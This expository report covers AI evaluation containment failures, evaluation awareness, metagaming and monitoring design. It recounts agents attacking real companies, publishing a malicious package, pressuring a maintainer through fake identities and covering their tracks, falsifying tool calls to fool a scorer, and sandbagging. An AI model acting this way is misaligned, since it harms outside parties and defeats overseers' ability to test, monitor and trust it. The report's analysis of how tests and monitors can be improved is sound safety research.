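Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models involved, caused the most serious failure. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real website. In four runs, Claude struggled to reach the fictional target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

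Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public Python package registry. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real: "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed the concern because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

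The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, inferred that the target was real and stopped its attack without prompting.

Anthropic thinks the pattern across these incidents is consistent with newer models behaving better, but wants more tests. That caution is justified, because the models faced different exercises and two of the three incidents were single runs. Opus 4.7 was also better than Mythos 5 at recognising a real target, but worse at acting on that recognition. Even the prototype stopped only after it had broken in, which Anthropic considers too late.

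In July, Anthropic attributed most of this conduct to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the September assessment contradicts that explanation, and Anthropic found the models' reasoning to be biased. If so, Mythos 5 may have accepted weak evidence of a simulation because that conclusion let it continue. Giving a model more accurate information about its environment would then solve only part of the problem.

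### Several companies, one evaluator

Irregular's environments were also involved in incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The company, based in Tel Aviv and formerly called Pattern Labs, had raised $80 million in September 2025 and had Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as clients, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Meta's models also reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation during testing. A spokesperson for Irregular attributed this to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a case that Irregular had found, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

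In August, Irregular published an account of the shared fault. According to CyberScoop, Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its environments, and that this led some models to take offensive action in the real world. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds that Irregular denied there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and said no issues remained open. Anthropic's description of its own incidents supports the denial, since it says Claude used basic techniques and an open connection.

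The breaches at three developers are mostly evidence of one fault that they shared as customers, rather than of three independent failures of containment. The Next Web therefore calls it a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The shared connection does not explain why, once online, one model stopped and another carried on.

The shared fault also exposes a weakness in using outside specialists. Developers hire them partly to get environments more varied than their own, but if most developers hire the same specialist, they also share its mistakes. None of the three developers seems to have confirmed for itself that the connection was closed before its models began work. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every internet path beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and it is planning its fixes as though it were solely responsible.

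### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models attempted security challenges on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent broke out of them or tried to.

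Only the models' own training protected people elsewhere on the internet. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had seemed unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' terms, AISI had an inner protection but no outer one.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Commentators have sometimes mistaken these counts of actions for counts of agents. For example, Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* attributes two agents to OpenAI.

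Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, or about one in five, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are rough because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that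 in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Live monitoring of the test would probably have caught the activity sooner, and AISI is now building a system that can monitor tests as they run and block actions outside their scope. AISI will also require each grant of internet access to be justified, and check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. Both AISI and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe further analysis of Mythos 5's conduct.

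### Poor configuration or growing capability

People who examined these cases disagree about what went wrong. Some blame how testers set up the environments. In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Chaos Labs criticises testers for giving agents internet access and then relying on prompts to contain them. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, better engineering and clearer instructions would prevent most of the harm.

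The tests in Irregular's environments support this group most strongly. Those agents reached the internet without exploiting any flaw, so closing the connection would have kept them off it. Some of OpenAI's findings also support the group's view. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had evidently been giving persistent agents many problems that they could not solve honestly, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI later tested its models with the software and instructions it uses for customers, and found that their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that much of the conduct depended on the test conditions.

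The other group thinks the problem grows with the models' abilities. OpenAI takes this view in its security lessons, arguing that developers must expect models to find unknown flaws and attack the controls. AISI similarly says that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

The July intrusion is the best evidence for this second view. OpenAI had made mistakes, including a shared credential and a run that nobody stopped on 27 June. But after it found the compromise, repaired the server and blocked the known routes, the agents still got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker had known about. A weaker model would probably have stayed inside the same sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench also supports this view, since a newer model solved scenarios that every model had failed a few months earlier.

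AISI's test offers a rough comparison because all seven models had internet access. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have included one. Open access alone therefore does not explain the incident. AISI did find that faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve within scope, which supports the first group's view. But in some runs the agent went out of scope even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

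It is less clear whether the difference arose because Mythos 5 was better at deceiving a maintainer, more willing to try, or both. OpenAI's records suggest that ability and willingness can increase together. During one of the training runs for its research model, the model began probing forbidden infrastructure more often, because probing sometimes completed a task and earned reward. The longer a model could reason about an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to join the message board. So the persistence OpenAI had trained for, which makes agents useful on hard problems, also gave them more opportunities to leave the sandbox.

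The two explanations seem compatible to me only if capability changes what counts as good configuration. An unnoticed connection was always a mistake, but it did little harm when the model could not exploit it. With current models, a developer has to assume that an agent will find any such connection and may use it. For the coding agent, this means checking from inside the sandbox before every round that the network is closed, assuming the agent may take over the package server, and having someone on duty with the authority to stop the run.

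## Whether behaviour in a sandbox predicts behaviour outside

If the sandbox's boundary holds, the test harms nobody outside it. But the developer of the coding agent still has to predict what the agent will do for customers, and so far has evidence only from inside the sandbox. The prediction can be wrong because the sandbox differs from the real environment, the tasks leave out things users will ask for, or the model acts differently when it suspects a test.

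Singh and colleagues give the example of an imaginary robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulator may have been inaccurate because it idealised how the gripper yields on contact or left out the small timing delays of real hardware. But the tests may also have left out the one object that triggers behaviour an attacker planted in the arm's software, and even perfectly simulated physics would not have revealed that behaviour.

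A coding agent that behaves well in a sandbox could still fail outside it. The sandbox might contain small, tidy repositories when customers have huge, messy ones. Every task might be to fix one known bug, while customers also ask the agent to speed up a program or delete old data. Even with an exact copy of a customer's repository and a customer's own request, the agent might avoid tampering with the tests only because it thinks someone is grading it.

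A developer can narrow the first two gaps with more engineering and more tasks. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it depends on what the model infers, and more capable models infer more from the same clues.

### How recognition hides a fault

Suppose the coding agent would misbehave in 1 percent of real runs. It recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in all of them, and in the other 10 percent it acts as it would for a customer. It then misbehaves in 0.10 × 1 percent, or 0.1 percent, of tests, which is a tenth of the real rate.

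More generally, let m be the rate of misconduct when the model suspects nothing, k the rate when it suspects a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. The tests will show

t = (1 − r)m + rk.

In the example, k is zero. The formula assumes that the model never mistakes real work for a test, so that m is also the real rate.

Clean test results are much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. For a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of real runs and cannot recognise tests, 300 test runs would all be clean only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). If the model recognises most tests and so misbehaves in only 0.1 percent of them, all 300 would be clean about 74 percent of the time. The developer would then need roughly 3,000 clean runs to be as confident as 300 would allow if the model could not recognise tests.

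Multiplying the result by ten would fix this only if the developer knew r, the share of tests the agent recognises, which can change from one round of refinement to the next. If the next version of the agent recognises 99 percent of tests, the measured rate falls tenfold, to 0.01 percent, even though customers would see misconduct as often as before.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test only partly corrects the measured rate of misconduct. Suppose the agent recognises 900 of 1,000 tests but writes about it in only 450. In 100 of the remaining 550 runs, the agent did not recognise the test, and about one of those 100 contains misconduct. The measured rate is then 0.18 percent, still far below the true 1 percent. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts where the model did not mention an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough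 to rule out subtler awareness.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can distinguish a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it came from. Needham and colleagues did this in early work in 2025. The method measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether the question would occur to it while fixing a bug. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both the ability and the propensity of four models to distinguish tests from deployment while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

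Researchers can search a model's chain of thought for unprompted suspicion that it is being tested, usually with a monitor that flags any mention of a test. Apart from the monitor's errors, the count is a lower limit on how often the model recognised a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

A third approach is to look inside the network. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell from these numbers whether the model is in a test. If a probe works, it shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not be using it. The probe might even be detecting the neat formatting that many tests share.

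Steering can test whether a model's internal representation of being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers record the model's activations for pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test or real use, and take the difference. They then add that difference to the activations during a run, or subtract it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

None of these methods gives a trustworthy value for r. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

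### Metagaming during training

A model's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training even if nobody trains for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo Research, OpenAI examined checkpoints of its o3 model from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tests.

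The same measure stayed at zero on tests of ability. But a broader habit, which the researchers call metagaming, grew on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, beyond what the scenario itself says. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. In one scenario, o3 was told not to use code. It considered whether anyone could tell if it did, and decided to comply because a monitor might notice.

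In one scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. The model also did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it afterwards, which suggests it had simply become more inclined to think about graders.

The incentive also mattered. In a question-and-answer test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose, or sandbag. Over training, the model wrote more about being evaluated. This increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold blocked deployment. Sandbagging should worry developers who want to know how dangerous a model is, because a deliberately poor score looks like a lack of skill.

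Later training, which included alignment training, had uneven effects. On a programming task with no honest solution, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 percent at the end of the training period studied to 58.3 percent in the released o3. On the question-and-answer test, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and sandbagging from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well on the log test for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

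Even a careful reader can miss signs that a model suspects it is being checked. One model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be checking its work. Researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review, and a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

If awareness of being evaluated makes a model behave better, removing that awareness should make it behave worse. Apollo Research's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they injected it.

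Steering gave less clear results in the metagaming work, where its effect on behaviour varied from test to test. OpenAI tried it on o3 and on the late checkpoint, using several sets of paired texts, including some like those Anthropic had used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, misconduct disappeared whichever direction the researchers steered. The model's belief that it was being tested can't explain this, since steering one way should have strengthened that belief and steering the other way should have weakened it. The intervention may have disturbed something else. OpenAI concluded that "evaluation versus deployment" was the wrong concept, at least for this model.

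What the model thinks the test is for may better explain why its behaviour differs between a sandbox and real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models acted in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test measures whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The figures appear in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

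All six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They also wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, depending on the model, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. The test therefore made the models look less safe than they were.

The reason seems to be that many of them misjudged its purpose. Some took the warning for a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent reads. An agent that thinks it is being graded on resisting such instructions will ignore the warning. Runs succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model guessed the right objective, compared with 22.8 percent when it guessed the opposite.

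Those two numbers alone would not show that the guess caused the failure, because confusing cases might produce both the guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what the models were told. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

This is the best evidence so far on how awareness affects conduct, though according to the paper, the tests matched real cases only approximately and six models are a small sample. The evidence fits Hobbhahn's result if the models in his experiments mostly guessed correctly that the test was about honesty. In the formula above, k can be higher or lower than m, so awareness can make the measured rate too high or too low.

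OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between two versions of a coding agent, but not to tell customers how often either version will ignore a warning.

OpenAI's March work confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal Codex conversations, far below the rates of 4.6 percent and higher that Hsu and Arnesen found. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different models and definitions. Probably more important, Hsu and Arnesen looked at cases that contained something like a warning, and odd obstacles of that kind lead a model to treat the situation as a possible test.

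### When a model takes the real world for a test

A model can also mistake a real environment for a sandbox. One of Anthropic's models, for example, persuaded itself that a real target was simulated. How much weight should an agent give to being told that its surroundings are fake?

The coding agent's developer might begin every sandbox run with the words "This is a simulation. Nothing here is real." The developer reasonably wants to see everything the agent can do, but this statement doesn't change what the agent's commands do. If someone has left a connection open, the statement is false, and the agent may have no way to check. A customer could also paste the same words into a prompt, innocently or deliberately. If the agent is less careful whenever it reads them, anyone who can write to it can use them to make it act less carefully.

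Deleting the sentence doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may still conclude by itself that it is in a test. Suppose 99 out of every 100 unlocked production databases that a model comes across are props in a training exercise. It then finds one with a detail that is ten times as likely in a real system as in a fake one. The odds in favour of a test drop from 99 to 1 to 99 to 10, so a test is still about 91 percent likely. The model's reasoning would be sound, but if it then treated the database as a prop, it would risk damaging somebody's data in about 9 percent of such cases.

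An agent that mistakes a real system for a test can do lasting harm, which is much worse than the points it might lose by mistaking a test for a real system. It therefore makes sense for an agent to act as though its actions have real effects, even when it strongly suspects they don't. However, such an agent may refuse a legitimate hacking exercise and appear less capable than it is.

Stating the scope of a task avoids much of the problem of an agent not knowing whether it is in a sandbox. The instruction "You may attack only these two machines" applies whether or not the machines are real, so the agent gains nothing by arguing about whether they are.

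### Replaying real usage

To make tests less artificial, OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. This is harder with an agent, because a new model may run a command that the original never ran, and so has no recorded result. In that case, a separate language model generates a plausible result from a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls.

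Using a simulator covers a much wider range of work than most developers would think to invent, but its made-up results can reveal that the agent is being tested. For example, the simulator might list a file and then, three commands later, report that no such file exists. A real disk rarely does that, and a capable agent may notice.

Replaying old conversations also misses rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of including no such failure. Old conversations also show only what people asked of an older model. Customers will probably trust a better coding agent with bigger jobs, which aren't in the records yet.

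Developers can turn each failure they catch into a new test and then improve the model until it passes. OpenAI warns that this may keep selecting for models whose misconduct depends on whether anyone is watching, because the process acts only on misconduct that somebody caught. The company has become significantly more cautious about fitting models too closely to such tests, but it still thinks they are worth running.

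OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of compute to act as auditors and find failures that ordinary use seldom produces. An auditor alters a task, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating replacements for lost records without telling the user. These results show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would, since that depends on how often customers create the same conditions.

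### More realistic environments

Developers can also make sandboxes more realistic. UK AISI used Petri, Anthropic's open-source software for automated audits, to build a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a collaboration that included UK AISI and Anthropic, gave the audited model a real system prompt (the standing instructions that come with a product), real tools and the extra text that agent software normally inserts. Together with other techniques, this tripled the audits' win rate in comparisons of realism and substantially reduced how often models remarked, unprompted, on being in a test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also begun building scenarios from real internal transcripts.

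Fewer remarks are encouraging, but they could mean either that the model notices less or that it writes less about what it notices. The log test described above had the same ambiguity. OpenAI says that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card (the test report published with a model), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

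Models can recognise some tests because the tests have become famous. In one version of a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later Claude models never did so in the original test, but Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have affected the results, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The developer needs a scenario the model has never read about, since more convincing emails and file names would not remove that prior knowledge.

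### Simulated users and longer conversations

An agent's behaviour also depends on the person it is working for. Human testers are slow and expensive, and a poorly trained agent could harm them, so developers often have a language model play the user, usually by telling it to act as a person with a certain background. These simulated users tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real users, who leave out error messages, change their minds and get annoyed. Starting each conversation with a real person's first message helps, as does using more varied characters, but neither shows that the rest of the conversation is realistic.

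Simulated users can also distort a comparison between two versions of a model. In a randomised trial, the same kinds of people see both versions. A simulated user starts as a short description, and the language model playing the user fills in the rest during the conversation. If the new version of a coding agent explains its work in simpler terms, the language model may start playing the user as a beginner and asking beginners' questions. The developer would then be testing the two versions on different kinds of user.

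A developer can check whether an agent's behaviour with simulated users predicts its behaviour with people by giving both groups the same tasks and comparing the results. Whether the agent fails at similar rates with both, and whether the version that does better with simulated users also does better with people, matter more than whether the conversations look alike in every respect. The developer would need to repeat the comparison for new kinds of task, since a simulator that imitates a programmer well may imitate someone in distress poorly.

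Longer conversations reveal problems that a single question can't. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) covers a research post of 13 November 2026, in which Anthropic pointed out that people often get harmful information from a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can take a different course each time. The tested model fails if any reply is inappropriate.

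When a test counts a conversation as failed if any turn fails, its scores are hard to compare with those of single-question tests. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of failing at each turn would fail 9.6 percent of five-turn conversations, almost five times its single-turn rate. A developer should therefore keep the number of turns fixed when comparing versions and report it with the result. The number of turns should also reflect real use. Coding sessions may run for hundreds of steps, and a five-message test gives little evidence of how a model will behave at the two-hundredth.

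### More realism, weaker containment

Many of these improvements call for live websites, current software and real accounts, and so for the outside connections that weaken containment.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while doing a routine task. It had been asked to create and carry out examples of interacting with web pages, and it found a real page about the case and submitted the tip through a form. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions, but not submitting forms. Exame reports that the message went to spam and never reached the investigation. On a simulated website the tip would have been harmless, but the model might have noticed that the site was fake.

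Anthropic responded by restricting internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. According to Ryan, by November it had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. That was the right priority after a series of incidents, but for a time it left Anthropic with less evidence about how its models behave online, where many customers use them.

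Recorded web pages avoid some of the conflict. They work for a coding agent that needs to read documentation, but not for one that has to log in, post something or react to a page that changes. The developer can keep those functions disabled in the sandbox, as long as it doesn't claim to have tested them.

Anthropic's Siren test puts one sandbox inside another, as SandboxEscapeBench does. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Siren gives an agent a routine task in one of 26 deliberately weakened environments, with something useful just outside the boundary. An agent that breaks out enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world.

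Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or tried to reach outside the inner sandbox 21 to 32 percent of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the figure fell to about 2 percent or less, which is good support for stating the scope plainly. Misuse occurred in 25.8 percent of scenarios for Mythos 5, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 percent for the newer Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic attributes the drop to extra training, but it could also occur if the newer models were better at recognising bait, and the rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

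Siren's scenarios are built to tempt the models, so its rates do not estimate how often models behave this way in everyday use, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out. Nesting one sandbox inside another also leaves the outer one with the same realism problem. An agent that escapes the inner sandbox and finds no working internet has evidence that it is still in a sandbox, and the developer learns little about what it would have done next with a real connection.

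## Recording and reading what the model does

The third assumption, that the record shows what the model did and someone can read it, can fail in two ways. The coding agent may misbehave where nobody is recording, or the record may contain its misconduct without anyone noticing.

### Five layers of record

An agent's run leaves traces at several levels, from the data that crosses the network to the numbers inside the model.

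| Layer | What it shows | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The purpose, and anything the agent did without using the network | A security team or a cloud provider |
| Tool calls | The commands the agent issued and the results it got | What a program does after a command has started it | The team that runs the agent's software |
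| Transcript | The order of events in one run, with the instructions | Other runs, and anything lost through a crash or tampering | The training or evaluation team |
| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons the model wrote down | Reasons it left out or misdescribed | The developer, which may show outsiders only a summary |
| Activations | Internal patterns that go with, for example, deception | Patterns that no probe looks for | Whoever runs the model's weights |

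In round three, the coding agent downloaded a component with a password it had found. A network log would show a connection to the download site, which might look ordinary. The tool calls would show the command that sent the password, and the transcript would show that the agent had read the password in a configuration file ten steps earlier. Only the chain of thought could show that the agent knew it lacked permission, and only if the agent wrote that down.

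The lower layers reveal more about why a model acted, but they also depend more on the model. An agent writes its own chain of thought, whereas a firewall on another machine logs the agent's connections whatever the agent writes. The lower layers are harder for outsiders to access. A cloud provider can see some of the traffic without asking the developer, but almost nobody outside the developer's company can see the activations.

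A tool-call record can look more complete than it is. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers which promises about an agent's conduct someone could check against such a record. A promise to contact only listed hosts can be checked if the agent connects through a tool that records the destination. If the agent connects from the command line instead, the record may contain the command but no destination to compare with the list. Checking this promise would not have exposed the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other on the package server, because the server was on the list. The record would have to distinguish reading from writing to catch those.

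### The alarm at Alibaba

A case at the Chinese company Alibaba shows why it helps for someone outside the training team to keep a record. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on an agent model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. In one case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could give a computer there remote access.

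The paper states that the first signal came from this security equipment and "not from training curves", the graphs of scores and errors that a training team watches. This is plausible because a curve averages over many runs and tracks how well the model does its tasks, and an agent that mines cryptocurrency on the side can still finish its task and earn its reward.

The account comes from the team itself, but it is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter them. The firewall was only partly independent, since Alibaba Cloud belongs to the same group, but it was separate enough from the people and software that ran the training to catch something they had missed. The violations came and went across several runs with no clear pattern in time, and a network log alone can't distinguish a misbehaving agent from an outside intruder or a badly configured program. Finding the cause requires the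 training team's own records, so that somebody can match the traffic to what the agent was doing at the time.

A separate alarm also needs someone to act on it. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the security alert of 27 June.

Recent designs are meant to put more of the record out of the agent's reach. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs the agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its network and storage operations. The hardware isolates each machine from the other and from the host. The design was partly a response to audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. An agent that took over its own machine would still have to send its traffic through the other one, so the design protects the top layer of the table, but it doesn't reveal the agent's reasons.

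### Stopping an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check an action before it takes effect or read the record afterwards. Only a check beforehand helps with actions that can't be undone, such as the coding agent deleting a customer's database, because the developer needs to stop the command. For a bad habit that builds up over many runs, such as editing tests, later review works well and can be much more thorough.

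A monitor that stops actions has to classify them quickly, usually without information about what the agent will do next, and its mistakes interrupt legitimate work. If it wrongly blocks one command in a thousand, an agent that issues 500 commands has about a 39 percent chance of at least one wrong interruption (1 − 0.999^500). Developers therefore tend to block only a few dangerous kinds of command and leave the rest for later review.

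OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole of a long session and can pause it for the user to review. If the alarm is false, the user lets the model continue. This works for a programmer with one agent, but nobody can review every pause for thousands of agents in a training run. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, in its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex, OpenAI checks each agent at the end of a turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. Because a turn can contain many actions, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

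Such a check can limit harm that builds up over hours, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but it can't prevent harm done by a single command. To prevent that, the developer still depends on permissions and network rules, which don't require anyone to recognise bad intent.

### Ten serious cases in a million runs

Serious misconduct is rare in most settings, and this makes even a good monitor's alarms mostly false. Suppose a developer has a million runs, and ten of them contain something serious. Its monitor catches 90 percent of serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs. The alarms are then

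- true: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- false: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs 15 minutes for each alarm, reading them all takes about 250 hours, or six working weeks. A reviewer who has read 100 alarms chosen at random has about a 40 percent chance of having seen no serious case, and may reasonably start to suspect that the monitor is broken. The monitor missed one of the ten serious cases, and the reviewer will probably miss some of the other nine, because people who expect a false alarm read less carefully.

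Hiring more reviewers would help with checking the 1,009 alarms but not with finding the tenth case, which the monitor missed. The developer could make the monitor more sensitive. If it then caught 99 percent of serious cases and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless runs, it would catch nearly all ten but also raise 10,000 false alarms. In real searches, serious cases can be a far smaller share of the alarms than in either example. Anthropic's search had four incidents among 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

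The alarms therefore need filtering before people investigate them. If a second monitor reads the 1,009 alarms, keeps 90 percent of the true ones and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones, about eight true alarms and ten false ones remain. One person can investigate those properly in a day or two, though the second monitor will have dismissed roughly one true alarm. This estimate assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the chain of thought, a model that writes nothing suspicious there gets past both.

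OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind, with four automated stages before a human responds. Probes that need little compute first screen the model's activations, with a low threshold for flagging. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail and can read earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This last stage is in principle the most valuable, because it uses records that the model doesn't write.

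OpenAI isn't yet sure that the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity the probes don't flag. This sample is enough to reveal a common kind of failure that the probes overlook, but the single missed case in the example would have a 95 percent chance of being left out. OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, without using the probes.

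### Reading the Hugging Face record

After the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had very little time to read a very large record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits in July and August.

They had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. To read all the transcripts, each of the three would have had to finish about 70 a day.

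The researchers checked the two sources against each other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 percent of it, because many had gaps. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

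The agents' chain of thought showed their reasons for the attack, which network logs would not have shown. METR found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the test answers, which had seemed the obvious motive. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because it might help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

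At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications designed to be harder to find. The agents wanted to mislead the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, and METR is not sure why. The chain of thought is the part of the record that depends most on the model, yet here it exposed tampering in the tool calls, which most people would trust more. Developers shouldn't rely on the chain of thought to expose such tampering again.

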